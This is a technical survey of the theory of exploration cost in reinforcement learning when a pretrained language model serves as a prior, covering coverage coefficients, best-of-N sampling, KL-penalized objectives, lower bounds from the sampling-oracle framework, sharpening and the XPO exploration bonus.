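# Sample complexity of exploration in reinforcement learning with pretrained priors

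## What exploration costs and what a pretrained prior can change

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent or learner, improves by acting and receiving a numerical reward, without examples of the correct action. The agent has to find out by trial which actions earn reward, a process called exploration. Learning that starts with no policy, data or belief about the task is usually called tabula rasa learning. Exploration takes few trials when reward is common, but when reward comes only at the end of a long run of correct choices, a tabula rasa learner may need a number of trials that grows exponentially with the length of the run.

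Few learners of practical interest now start that way. A language model is pretrained on a very large body of text before reinforcement learning begins, and a robot controller may start with recordings of people doing the task. Such starting points act as priors because they make some behaviours more likely than others before the first reward arrives. For several kinds of prior, theorists have worked out how many trials the prior saves and under what conditions. They have also had to distinguish savings in feedback from savings in computation, because a prior can reduce the amount needed of one without reducing the other.

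### Episodes, policies and sample complexity

The standard model of the problem is the Markov decision process. An episode lasts H steps. At each step the learner observes the current state, picks one of A actions and collects a reward, and the environment moves to a next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the chosen action. A policy is a rule, possibly random, that assigns actions to states. Its value is the expected total reward over an episode. In the bandit problem, the learner makes one choice, sees its reward and starts again. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) treats this as the special case H = 1.

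Sample complexity is the number of episodes an algorithm plays before it recommends a policy whose value is, with probability at least 1 − δ, within ε of the best possible. Some researchers measure regret instead, the total reward lost while learning. For problems with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020) proved in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* that no algorithm can guarantee success in fewer than about H³SA/ε² episodes, up to a constant and a factor of log(1/δ), when the transitions may differ from step to step. The BPI-UCBVI algorithm attains the same rate. This bound is polynomial in every quantity, so a learner with no prior can handle a problem with a few hundred states. But S can itself be exponential in H, which makes the bound exponential in H too.

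### The combination lock and the one-leaf tree

A learner that explores carelessly can fail even when there are few states. The usual example is the combination lock. The textbook version has H + 2 states and two actions. In each state along a chain, the good action moves the learner one state forward and the bad action sends it to a dead end for the rest of the episode. Only the good action in the last state of the chain gives a reward. A learner that picks actions at random reaches the reward with probability 2^−H, or A^−H if there are A actions and one good one per state. The popular ε-greedy rule, which usually takes the action that looks best and otherwise takes a random one, does no better because no action looks best until the learner first gets the reward.

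A systematic learner opens the lock quickly if it can tell when it has landed in the dead end. It repeats the actions that have worked so far, tries something new at the first state where it has no record, and notes whether the chain continues. With two actions, each failed episode reveals the correct action in at least one more state, so the learner opens a 20-step lock by the 21st episode. Optimism generalises this idea. An optimistic algorithm keeps deliberately high estimates of the value of actions it has rarely tried, and acts as if those estimates were true. If they are close to the truth along the path it follows, its policy is nearly optimal; otherwise, the episode supplies data where they are wrong. Algorithms built on optimism have guarantees polynomial in S, A and H.

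If the chain is replaced with a tree, each of the A actions at each node leads to a new node, no two paths meet, and only one of the A^H leaves gives a reward. A clever exploration strategy helps very little here, because a trial that ends at an unrewarded leaf rules out that leaf but gives no information about the others. A learner that never repeats a path finds the reward after trying about half of the leaves on average, which is only a factor of two better than the A^H trials needed on average by guessing at random.

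Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016) formalized this in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations*. For any algorithm, there is an instance on which it has at most a two-thirds chance of finding a policy within ε of the best, even after a constant times A^H/ε² episodes. The 1/ε² comes from noise in the reward, since it takes about 1/ε² visits to identify a leaf that gives a reward slightly more often than the rest. Their instance has only 2H underlying states, but the learner cannot see them. Its observations give no sign of progress, so it has to treat every sequence of actions as a separate case, as in a tree. A lock takes 21 episodes to solve when the learner can see its states, and on the order of a million when they are hidden.

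Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2016), in *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable*, stress that the A^H lower bound holds even when the learner chooses from a class of candidate value functions small enough to pose no difficulty in ordinary supervised learning. Supervised learning is easier because its data come from a fixed distribution, whereas in reinforcement learning the learner's own policy determines which data it sees.

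### Where a language model fits

A language model takes a prompt x and produces an answer y, and a person, test suite or proof checker returns a reward r(x, y). The model is the policy, and it assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible answer. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) describes two ways of looking at this setting.

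Generating an answer can be treated as a single choice among whole answers or as a sequence of token choices. The first view gives a contextual bandit, where the prompt is the context and each possible answer is an action. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model emits one at a time, there are about 10^94 answers of 20 tokens. The second view gives a tree of states. Each state is the prompt together with the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token. The learner can work out every transition in advance, so observing transitions adds no information. The two views therefore describe the same statistical problem as long as reward arrives only for the finished answer.

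Outcome reward scores only the finished answer, so a language model searching for a single correct answer faces the same problem as in the one-leaf tree. Process reward scores each step, so the problem is again like the lock with visible dead ends.

### A running example and the coverage coefficient

In a task with 20 steps, 2 actions per step and one correct path out of 2^20, a policy that picks uniformly at random succeeds on average once in 1,048,576 tries. A pretrained base policy that picks the right action with probability 0.8 at each step along the path succeeds with probability 0.8^20, about 0.0115, or once in 87 tries. Starting from this base policy reduces the expected number of tries to the first success by a factor of about 12,000, even though the learner has no information about the reward.

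The figure 87 is this base policy's coverage coefficient, C. C is the largest ratio, over all answers, of the target policy's probability of giving an answer to the base policy's probability of giving it. When the target always gives the one correct answer, C is one over the base policy's probability of that answer. A smaller C is better, and C = 1 means the base policy already matches the target.

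The definition varies slightly between papers. Foster et al. take the maximum over prompts as well as answers. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang et al., 2026) uses the expected number of draws until an optimal answer appears, averaged over prompts. This version allows for prompts with many optimal answers. Both versions equal 87 in the running example.

The token-level coverage coefficient is the same ratio computed one step at a time, given the steps already produced. Here it is 1/0.8 = 1.25, and 1.25^20 gives the earlier figure of about 87. Foster et al. note that the coverage coefficient can be 2^H or more even when the token-level coefficient is at most 2. The table below varies the base policy's probability of the right action at each step and the length of the task.

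| Probability of the right action | Token-level coefficient | Coverage coefficient, 20 steps | Coverage coefficient, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1,048,576 | about 10^30 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 87 | 4.9 billion |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 8.2 | 38,000 |
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 2.8 | 169 |

As the last column shows, C still grows exponentially with H when the base policy's quality per step is fixed, though with a smaller base. To hold C at 87 over 100 steps, the base policy would need to choose the correct action with probability about 0.956 at each step. In general, its error rate per step has to shrink in proportion to 1/H to keep C constant.

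The example is unrealistically easy in one respect. With 0.8 on the right action everywhere, a learner could find the correct path on the first try by taking the most probable action at each step. Real base models give some wrong actions high probability. Suppose instead that the policy gives the right action probability 0.95 at sixteen of the steps and 0.40 at the other four. Taking the most probable action then fails every time, while sampling succeeds once in about 89 tries. The coverage coefficient barely changes, from 87 to about 89, but the token-level coefficient doubles from 1.25 to 2.5 because it depends only on the worst step. From here on, this report uses the uniform 0.8 policy because it is easier to calculate with.

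### Best-of-N sampling

The simplest way to use coverage is best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers independently from the base policy, scores each one and returns the answer with the highest score. It leaves the model unchanged and practitioners use it widely, so it is a natural baseline for more elaborate methods.

If the base policy gives an optimal answer to a prompt with probability p, all N draws miss with probability (1 − p)^N ≤ exp(−pN) ≤ 1/(pN). If C is the average of 1/p over prompts, the overall chance of failure is at most C/N, so N = C/ε draws per prompt are enough to keep it at or below ε. For C = 87 and ε = 0.05, this is 1,740 draws per prompt.

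The bound C/ε asks for many more draws than the exact calculation when all prompts are equally hard. If every prompt has p = 0.0115, then 259 draws already push the failure rate below 5 percent, because the chance of missing falls exponentially in N. The bound divides by ε to allow for prompts that differ in difficulty. Suppose 86 percent of prompts are trivial and the other 14 percent have a correct answer of probability 1 in 615. The average C is again 87, but Best-of-N now needs about 630 draws to fail on no more than 5 percent of prompts. Unevenness can't raise the number much further, since C/ε exceeds the worst case only by a factor of e, about 2.7. A bound in *The Coverage Principle* (2025) restores the logarithmic dependence on 1/ε. It uses the coverage profile, which is the share of good answers whose probability under the model is too low by a given factor, and adds that share to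 the error.

All of this assumes that the scores are right. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) studied the common case in which a learned reward model stands in for the true reward. They measure its quality by the squared error averaged over the base policy's answers, which can hide large errors on rare answers. For example, an answer with probability 1/87 can have an error more than nine times the root-mean-square error. For any method that uses only the base policy and the reward model, they construct a case in which it falls short of the target by at least a quarter of √C times the root-mean-square error. If C = 87 and the root-mean-square error is 0.1, the shortfall is at least 0.23 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. Drawing more answers eventually makes the result worse, because a larger N brings in more of the rare answers that the reward model overrates.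 On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they found that accuracy under Best-of-N first rose with N and then declined. Coverage therefore limits how many draws are needed to get a good answer, but picking it out also requires accurate scores.

### The forms a prior can take

A base policy is the most familiar prior and the one that matters most for language models. Other priors each affect the running example differently.

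A dataset of past episodes can serve as a prior, but the learner cannot draw more episodes from it. If the dataset holds fifty episodes from the 0.8 policy, there is a 56 percent chance that none of them contains the rewarded path. A thousand episodes would contain eleven or twelve successes on average. The counterpart of C for datasets is concentrability, which compares how often a good policy visits each state-action pair with how often that pair appears in the data.

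A start-state distribution lets the learner begin episodes in the middle of the task. If it can start at any point along the correct path, it can work backwards, using at most two trials to find the last action, two more to find the one before, and no more than 40 for the whole path. This relies on the learner recognising states it has seen before. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that resets to a well-spread start distribution are not enough for sample-efficient learning in a lock where each state draws its observations from an exponentially large set, if the learner has no guarantee that its policy class contains the best policy. *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets* (2026) uses a related construction that divides the task into √H blocks of √H steps, all governed by one hidden key. Without resets, the learner needs a number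 of episodes exponential in √H to guess the key, and resets do not help because the observations reveal almost nothing about it.

Pretrained features are a prior about which answers are similar. They describe each answer with a moderate number of measurements, so a reward for one answer also gives the learner information about answers with similar descriptions. A belief over tasks is a probability distribution over the problems the learner might face. If it narrows the correct path to eight equally likely candidates, the learner needs at most eight trials, however large the tree is.

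Structure in the environment can also substitute for a good prior. For example, coverability requires only that some distribution, even one the learner can't access, covers every policy under consideration. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) gives an algorithm whose sample complexity scales with coverability.

### Staying close to the base policy

Reinforcement learning on a pretrained model usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting point, partly to stabilise training and partly to keep abilities that the reward does not measure. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over the answers that the new policy π produces, where π_ref is the base policy in its role as reference. With J(π) for the expected reward and β for the weight on the penalty, the learner maximises

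J_β(π) = J(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

This objective has an explicit solution, the base policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

π_β(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the average of exp(r(x, y)/β) over the base policy's answers and makes the probabilities sum to one. To see that nothing beats it, one can expand the definitions and find that any other policy π falls short of π_β by exactly β · KL(π ‖ π_β), which is never negative and is zero only when the two policies agree.

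The formula also bounds the coverage coefficient C. The ratio of π_β to π_ref is exp(r/β)/Z. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the numerator is at most exp(R_max/β) and Z is at least 1, so C for the penalised optimum is at most exp(R_max/β), however poor the base policy. In the running example, where the reward is 1 for the correct path and 0 otherwise, the values are as follows.

| β | Cap exp(1/β) | C of the penalised optimum | Its probability of the correct path |
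|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.9 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 55 | 34 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 86 | 0.996 |

A heavy penalty makes C small by keeping the optimal policy close to the base policy. At β = 1, the optimal policy finds the correct path only 3% of the time, and the base policy is already within 0.01 of the best penalised score, so there is almost nothing to learn. Always taking the correct path has a divergence of log 87, about 4.5, and the reward outweighs the penalty only when β is below roughly 0.22. A guarantee on J_β is therefore hard to interpret without knowing β, and when β is small enough for the guarantee to be meaningful, the cap is too loose to help.

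### Two costs

Learning with a pretrained model uses two kinds of query. A reward query requests feedback on one answer, and may involve a human judge or a long verification run. A sampling query draws one sample from the pretrained model and requires only computation. Foster and his co-authors count the two separately, in a framework where the learner can access the model only by sampling from it. The weak version of the framework allows sampling only from the base policy, while the strong version allows sampling from any policy in the learner's class.

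Best-of-N with an outside judge spends the two in equal amounts, since it submits every answer it draws. Pretrained features make it possible to separate them. The simplest policy class that uses them is the softmax-linear class,

π_θ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩/β),

where φ(x, y) is a fixed list of d features of the answer, θ is a list of d weights to learn, and ⟨θ, φ⟩ is their weighted sum. It corresponds to retraining only the last layer of a network and freezing the rest. If the reward is itself a weighted sum of the features, the penalised optimum π_β belongs to this class, so the class satisfies realizability, the assumption that the learner's candidates include the right one.

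In a variant of the running example, the reward is the share of the 20 actions that are correct, measured without noise, and the features record the action taken at each step. The reward is then a weighted sum with 21 unknowns, a constant and one weight per step. The learner draws answers from the base policy and queries the reward only when an answer's features are not a linear combination of those already scored. After 21 reward queries, it can predict the reward of any answer from its features. In the weak framework, it must still draw from the base policy until it gets the fully correct answer, which takes 87 draws on average. With a uniform base policy, it would still need 21 reward queries, but about a million draws.

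## The view that coverage by the pretrained model sets the cost

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, and Huang et al., argue that a pretrained model makes reinforcement learning practical because it can already produce good answers, if only occasionally. The learner draws answers from the model, recognises the good ones and makes them more frequent, so most of the resources go to drawing answers. If this is right, any tight lower bound on the resources needed for learning should depend on the coverage coefficient C.

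The mechanism is easiest to see in REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, which raises the probability of each sampled answer in proportion to its reward. An answer that earns 0 contributes nothing to the update. Huang and colleagues, in their 2026 theory of policy optimisation, point out that this makes the estimated gradient zero unless the batch contains a correct answer. In the 20-step running example, 48 percent of batches of 64 answers from the base policy contain no correct answer and so produce no update. With 100 steps, only about one batch in 77 million contains a correct answer.

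The same authors call good coverage a "central premise" of post-training, the training that follows pretraining. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence for this in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. They drew 50 answers per question from seven language models on six sets of questions, and most models gave the correct answer at least once on most questions. But four of the six sets were true-or-false or multiple-choice, and 50 blind guesses among four options would almost always include the right one, so the two mathematics sets, GSM8K and MATH, are better evidence.

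### The sampling-oracle framework

REINFORCE is only one algorithm, and a better one might not have to rely on lucky samples. To prove a result about all algorithms, Foster and colleagues first had to specify what an algorithm may do. Before learning starts, the learner knows the set of prompts, the set of possible answers and the set of weight vectors θ it may choose from. It does not know the base policy's probabilities or the features φ(x, y) of any answer.

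The learner gets this information from a sampling oracle, a black box that returns one answer per call. With the weak oracle, the learner chooses a prompt and receives an answer drawn from the base policy, along with that answer's features. With the strong oracle, it also chooses a weight vector θ, and the answer is drawn from π_θ instead. Setting θ to zero gives the base policy, so the strong oracle can do everything the weak one can.

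The learner may then submit answers to a reward oracle, which returns an unbiased but possibly noisy score. It can withhold answers that look uninformative and choose each query based on all earlier scores. When it stops, it outputs a policy. It succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's penalised objective J_β is within ε of the best possible.

Each call to the sampling oracle takes some time, so a lower bound on the number of calls is also a lower bound on running time. Optimisation theorists have long counted function evaluations for the same reason. Foster and his co-authors prove their lower bounds against the strong oracle and design their algorithms for the weak one, which strengthens both kinds of result. The strong oracle is a generous assumption, because multiplying the probability of every whole answer by exp(⟨θ, φ⟩/β) does not, in general, give a policy that a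 network of the same form can generate token by token. The weak oracle requires only samples from the model itself, which any language model can supply.

### What passive exploration costs in feedback

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons between pairs of answers without fitting a separate reward model. It uses the formula for the penalised optimum, under which β · log(π_β/π_ref) equals the reward minus a constant that depends only on the prompt. For two answers to the same prompt, the constant cancels, so β times the difference in their log-ratios equals the difference in their rewards. DPO fits the policy to satisfy this equality. In each round, online DPO fits a policy to the data so far, draws two answers from that policy, obtains feedback on them and adds them to the data. The exploration is passive because the learner gets feedback on whatever answers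 its current policy produces.

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* gives the original lower bound for online DPO, using a problem with only one choice between two answers. For any β below about 0.087, there is a base policy with which online DPO can run for ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds and, with constant probability, produce only policies whose J_β is at least 1/8 below the best. At β = 0.01, that is about 134,000 rounds. The base policy gives the better answer a tiny probability, so the learner keeps comparing the worse answer with itself. A learner that deliberately tried the other answer would soon learn which was better.

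Foster and his co-authors express the cost in terms of coverage. For a fixed accuracy and a small number of features, online DPO needs at least a constant times

min{C, exp(R_max/β)}

reward queries, where C is the coverage coefficient of the penalised optimum π_β. Since that coefficient never exceeds exp(R_max/β), the minimum is simply C, and the exponential term records how large C can get at a given β. They also note that online DPO succeeds with a number of reward queries polynomial in C, the number of features and 1/ε. C is therefore the right measure for passive exploration, up to polynomial factors.

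In the 20-step example with β = 0.1, the bound is on the order of 86 reward queries, which is tolerable. With 100 steps and β = 0.02, it is about 5 billion. A proof checker might be able to answer that many queries for a single prompt with a lot of compute, but human judges could not.

### A lower bound for every algorithm

Active exploration can reduce the amount of feedback needed. XPO, which adds an exploration bonus to online DPO, needs a number of reward queries that depends on the number of features and not on the coverage coefficient C. However, Theorem 2.1 of Foster et al., their main negative result, shows that the amount of computation still depends on C.

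The theorem covers problems in which the weight vectors fill the unit ball in d dimensions, features have length at most 1, rewards lie between 0 and 1, the penalised optimum has coverage coefficient at most C, and there are at most Y possible answers. Any algorithm that succeeds on all such problems must make either at least Y/8 reward queries or at least a constant times

min{exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)), C}

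sampling queries. This holds even with the strong oracle, and one prompt is enough to prove it.

The alternative of Y/8 reward queries is there because a learner that knows the list of possible answers can skip sampling and submit them one by one until one earns a reward. The framework allows this, but it takes about as much feedback as tabula rasa learning in the one-leaf tree.

The term exp(β²d/2) reflects the difficulty of guessing a good weight vector, and it makes the theorem informative only when the features are high-dimensional. With d = 21 and β = 0.1 it equals 1.11, so the theorem gives no useful bound. This is expected, because 21 noiseless scores can determine all the weights in such a problem, and the strong oracle can then sample from the optimal policy. Once d is at least 1/β³, exp(β²d/2) is at least as large as exp(1/(2β)) and no longer affects the minimum. The term exp(1/(2β))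 appears because the KL penalty for a target too far from the base policy exceeds the gain in reward.

The table applies the theorem to problems with the same C as the running example, with β and d chosen so that C is the smallest of the three terms.

| | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy's probability of the correct answer | 0.0115 | 2 × 10^−10 |
| C | 87 | 4.9 billion |
| Weight on the penalty, β | 0.1 | 0.02 |
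| Number of features, d | 1,000 | 125,000 |
| exp(β²d/2) | 148 | 72 billion |
| exp(1/(2β)) | 148 | 72 billion |
| Sampling queries needed, up to a constant | 87 | 4.9 billion |
| Reward queries that would avoid them, Y/8 | 131,072 | 1.6 × 10^29 |

At 100 steps per draw, 4.9 billion draws is about 490 billion generated steps for one prompt. The smaller β is needed because at β = 0.1 the optimal policy under the penalty would take the correct path only about four times in a million.

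### The hidden answer

The proof starts from a single prompt with Y possible answers. The base policy gives a default answer probability 1 − 1/C. Foster and his co-authors pick an answer y* at random from the other Y − 1 and give it probability 1/C. They also pick a random direction θ* on the unit sphere in d dimensions. The feature vector φ(y) is θ* for y* and zero for every other answer, so the reward ⟨θ*, φ(y)⟩ is 1 for y* and 0 for the rest. In the running example, y* is the correct path and the default answer stands in for all the wrong ones.

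A learner with the strong oracle can try to steer the sampling towards y*. Drawing from π_θ multiplies the odds of y* by exp(⟨θ, θ*⟩/β). With β = 0.1 and θ = θ*, the factor is about 22,000 and the oracle returns y* 99.6 percent of the time. But the learner does not know θ*. In 1,000 dimensions, a random direction typically has an inner product of about 0.03 with θ*, which raises the probability of y* only from 1.15 to about 1.6 percent. To do much better, the learner needs an inner product above β, which a random direction achieves with probability at most exp(−β²d/2), or 0.7 percent here. The learner can therefore either search the ball for the right direction, which takes a number of queries exponential in d, or keep drawing from something close to the base policy until y* appears, which takes about C draws.

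Adaptive choices help little, because the learner has almost nothing to adapt to before y* appears. Foster and his co-authors make this precise by comparing the real run with an imaginary one in which the sampling oracle always returns the default answer and the reward oracle always returns zero. In the imaginary run, the learner gets no information about y*, so its final policy gives y* a probability of at most 1/(Y − 1) on average. The best policy has a penalised score of at least 1 − β log C, which is at least 1/2 when C ≤ exp(1/(2β)). The learner in the imaginary run therefore comes within 1/4 of the best score at most half the time.

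A successful algorithm must do so at least three-quarters of the time, so the real run must depart from the imaginary one with probability at least one quarter. Each sampling query causes a departure with probability at most a constant times 1/C + exp(−β²d/2), and each reward query with probability at most 1/(Y − 1). If the learner makes fewer than Y/8 reward queries, together they cause a departure with probability at most slightly more than one eighth. The sampling queries must account for the remaining probability, which requires on the order of min(C, exp(β²d/2)) of them.

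Once the learner has drawn y*, one reward query confirms it. This construction requires almost no feedback, and the difficulty lies entirely in the search, so a faster judge or a better reward model would not reduce it. The bound is also close to what an algorithm can achieve. SpannerSampling, the algorithm from Foster et al., uses only the weak oracle and makes a number of sampling queries linear in C, up to polynomial factors in the other quantities.

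### Sharpening

In the theory of sharpening, there is no outside reward. Models often judge answers better than they produce them, so sharpening trains a model to give directly the answers it could otherwise find only by sampling many and picking the best. Huang, Block and their co-authors study the simplest version, in which an answer's score is its log-probability under the base model. The model already contains the information needed to identify the best answer, and computing the probability of a given answer takes one pass through the network. But finding the most probable answer is NP-hard in the worst case, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

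A model counts as sharpened if, on all but a fraction ε of prompts, it gives the base model's most probable answer with probability at least 1 − δ. A δ just below one half is enough in practice, because taking the most probable token at each step then recovers that answer. The learner draws n prompts and N answers to each from the base model, for a total of n · N samples, and sees the probability of every answer it draws. Here C is the average of 1/p over prompts, where p is the base model's probability of its most probable answer.

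Huang and colleagues prove that, for a suitable class Π of models, every sharpening algorithm needs at least a constant times

C · log|Π| / (ε² · (1 + log(C/ε)))

samples. In their construction log|Π| is proportional to d · (1 + log(C/ε)), where d is a free parameter for the richness of the class, so the bound reduces to C · d/ε². For C = 87 and ε = 0.05 this is 34,800 samples for each unit of d.

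A simple method matches this lower bound up to logarithmic factors and the dependence on δ. It runs Best-of-N with about C/ε answers per prompt on about log|Π|/(δε) prompts, then trains the model on the winners by supervised learning. Choosing the number of answers separately for each prompt improves the dependence on ε from 1/ε² to 1/ε, but the factor of C remains. With 50 samples per prompt, the method raised the accuracy of Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, on the MATH problems by about 19 percent relative to taking the most probable token at each step.

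The result strengthens the case for coverage because the dependence on C remains even without feedback. However, it is a worst-case result over model classes. The same paper shows that a version of XPO can sharpen softmax-linear models with a number of samples that is polynomial in the number of features and independent of C. That number excludes the computation needed for each new policy, and Theorem 2.1 applies to this computation whenever the learner has to discover the features by sampling.

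### If the learner knows more

Everything in Theorem 2.1 depends on what the learner does not know at the start, so it helps to relax the assumptions one at a time.

Commercial interfaces to language models often report the log-probabilities of the tokens they generate, which the sampling oracle does not. Foster and his co-authors left open whether their lower bound still holds when the learner sees this information. The sharpening bound already holds when the learner sees the log-probabilities of whole answers. *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (Rege, 2026) goes further and gives the learner the model's full distribution over next tokens at every point of each answer it draws. This does not help with any part of the tree that the draws fail to reach. If two models differ only beyond a certain partial answer, a draw that never reaches it looks the same under both,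 so q draws can distinguish the models with an advantage of at most q times the probability that a single draw reaches it.

Rege's hard case is close to the running example. The model gives the right token slightly higher probability along one hidden path and is uniform everywhere else. With two actions and probability 0.8 on the right one, telling apart two models that differ only in the last step takes at least 23 draws for 20 steps and 1.3 billion for 100. On this family, the number of draws is no longer exponential if the learner can return to a partial answer and resample the next token. But this does not work in general. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) gives lower bounds exponential in the number of steps for samplers that can continue from any partial answer and also evaluate it with an approximate reward model.

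A more serious objection is that a learner that knew all the features in advance would find y* in the hidden-answer problem at once, without drawing anything, because y* is the only answer whose features are not zero. Foster and his co-authors acknowledge this and say that if the features were known, the problem would need a rule that the learner may submit to the judge only answers it has already drawn. They consider it more natural to treat the features as unknown.

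How much this matters depends on how the learner can access the features. Suppose it can look up the features of any answer, but only one answer at a time. Each lookup finds y* with probability at most about 1/(Y − 1), just as a reward query does, so the same proof works with one more exception, for learners that make close to Y lookups. A language model is in roughly this position, because one pass through the network gives the features of any chosen answer.

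Now suppose the learner has a usable formula for the features. In the earlier variant of the running example with 21 unknown weights, it still needs 21 reward queries to find them, but it can then find the best path by picking the better action at each step. It needs no draws from the base policy, and the number of reward queries doesn't depend on C, whether the task has 20 steps or 100.

In general, the learner needs a way to find the answer y that maximises ⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩ for given weights θ. A large literature on linear bandits assumes an oracle that does this. Foster et al. note that optimising and sampling are equivalent, up to polynomial factors, when the feature vectors form a convex set, but not in general. So the claim that coverage sets the amount of computation holds for learners that can find good answers only by sampling them. A network that is frozen except for its last layer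 is probably such a learner, since its features are easy to compute for a given answer but there is no known shortcut for maximising over all answers.

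## The view that structure in the problem makes coverage unnecessary

Theorem 2.1 gives a lower bound on computation in terms of the coverage coefficient C, but no similar bound on feedback. Classical exploration theory, which was developed for learners with no pretrained model, explains why a learner can need much less feedback than computation. A score for one answer usually carries information about others, so a learner that chooses informative trials needs few of them, whatever probability the base policy gives to the best answer. The theory depends on the kind of generalisation available, and some kinds that look sufficient are not.

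### Optimism and elimination in a linear problem

The simplest case is a single prompt where the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, r(y) = ⟨θ*, φ(y)⟩, and each query returns the reward with some noise. Without noise, d well-chosen queries settle the weights, as in the earlier variant with 21 unknowns. With noise, the learner has to average, and it fits the weights by least squares. The fit is precise along directions of feature space that the learner has queried often and vague along the others. The usual measure of vagueness for an answer y is its width,

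w(y) = √( φ(y)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ(y) ),

where Σ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over the queries so far. After n queries along one direction, an answer in that direction has a width of about 1/√n, while an answer at right angles to it still has a width of 1. With high probability, the predicted reward of every answer is off by at most about √d · w(y).

An optimistic learner queries the answer with the highest upper estimate, which is the predicted reward plus √d · w(y). An elimination learner discards every answer whose upper estimate is below another answer's lower estimate, then queries the remaining answer with the largest width. Both stop when the widths of the answers still under consideration are small enough.

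The determinant of Σ gives a bound on how many queries this takes. Querying an answer of width w multiplies the determinant by 1 + w². If the features have length at most 1, the determinant cannot exceed (1 + T/d)^d after T queries, so only about d/w² queries, up to a logarithmic factor, can have width w or more. The learner needs √d · w to be at most ε, so w² can be at most ε²/d, and about d²/ε² queries are enough. Informally, there are d directions, and each needs d/ε² queries because small errors in d separate weights add up.

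For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, this gives 10,000 queries, up to constants and logarithms, regardless of the base policy or the length of the task. A passive learner needs on the order of C queries, which is 4.9 billion in the running example with 100 steps, so active exploration reduces the feedback needed by a factor of nearly half a million.

With 20 steps, C is only 87, so sampling from the base policy and scoring the results needs far fewer samples than the 10,000 deliberate queries. The advantage of structure also shrinks as the number of features grows. The last layer of a large network may have 4,000 features, for which d²/ε² is 1.6 billion, only a third of the 100-step value of C. The reward may depend on a handful of those directions, but the bound counts every direction that the learner cannot rule out in advance. Even the one-leaf tree is a linear problem if it has one feature per leaf,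 but with d = 2^20, each query gives information about a single leaf and the guarantee is useless.

### The exploration bonus in XPO

Turning optimism into a training method for language models takes some care, because a learner cannot compute an upper estimate for each of 10^94 answers. XPO avoids the need to. In each round it draws one answer from the current policy and one from the base policy, obtains a preference between them and adds the pair to its data. It then chooses the policy that minimises the usual DPO loss plus a bonus term,

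α · Σ log π(ỹ_i),

where ỹ_1, ỹ_2 and so on are the answers drawn from the base policy so far, and α is a small positive number. Since the learner minimises this sum, the bonus pushes probability away from answers that the base policy already produces.

The equality behind DPO shows why the bonus is a form of optimism. Every policy in the class implies a reward model through β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = r(y) − V. The constant V, which cancels in DPO, is the best penalised score attainable if that reward model is right. For a given r(ỹ), a lower log π(ỹ) means a higher V. Among policies that fit the preferences equally well, the bonus therefore selects the one whose reward model has the highest attainable score.

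On the problem with two answers, online DPO can stall by comparing the common answer with itself. The outcome of that comparison is random, so the DPO loss is the same for every policy. The bonus then favours a policy that rarely gives the common answer. In the next round, the policy produces the rare answer and the base policy produces the common one, so the comparison is informative. If the rare answer is worse, the DPO loss soon outweighs the bonus.

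For linear problems, *Exploratory Preference Optimization* proves that after T rounds the shortfall in J_β is at most about R_max · exp(2R_max) · √(d²/T). Foster and colleagues state the corresponding number of reward queries as d²/ε². The exponential factor comes from the use of preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of preferring one answer is a logistic function of the difference in reward, so when the difference is large, the outcome is almost certain and gives little information about how large the difference is. For rewards between 0 and 1, the factor multiplies the number of queries by e⁴, about 55. The 10,000 queries become about 550,000, still about 9,000 times fewer than 4.9 billion. The bound has no term in exp(1/β), so the learner can take β close to zero and get a guarantee on the reward itself from the one on the penalised objective.

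The experimental evidence is thin. The XPO paper reports training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, with a preference model as the judge, and comparing it with the same procedure without the bonus. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the model scored 27.2 with the bonus and 24.9 without it. On GSM8K, it scored 76.0 with the bonus and 72.9 without it. The paper also reports that runs with different random seeds can differ by three or four points, so gains of this size could be chance. GSM8K is a poor test of a method designed for problems where the base policy almost never succeeds, because the base model already scored 73.5. The bonus also makes the training objective non-convex, and no one has shown how to minimise it in polynomial time.

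### Coverability

The linear case relies on known features. A second kind of structure concerns the environment, and it explains how few distinct places a learner can be sent to. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, start from concentrability, the measure of how well a dataset covers what policies do. They define coverability as the best concentrability that any distribution could achieve:

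C_cov = min over μ of the largest ratio d_h^π(s, a) / μ_h(s, a),

where the largest ratio is over policies π in the class, steps h, states s and actions a, and d_h^π(s, a) is the probability that π is in state s and takes action a at step h. The best μ gives each pair a weight proportional to the highest probability that any policy can give it. Coverability is therefore also equal to the sum of those highest probabilities, taken at the worst step. That makes it easy to compute.

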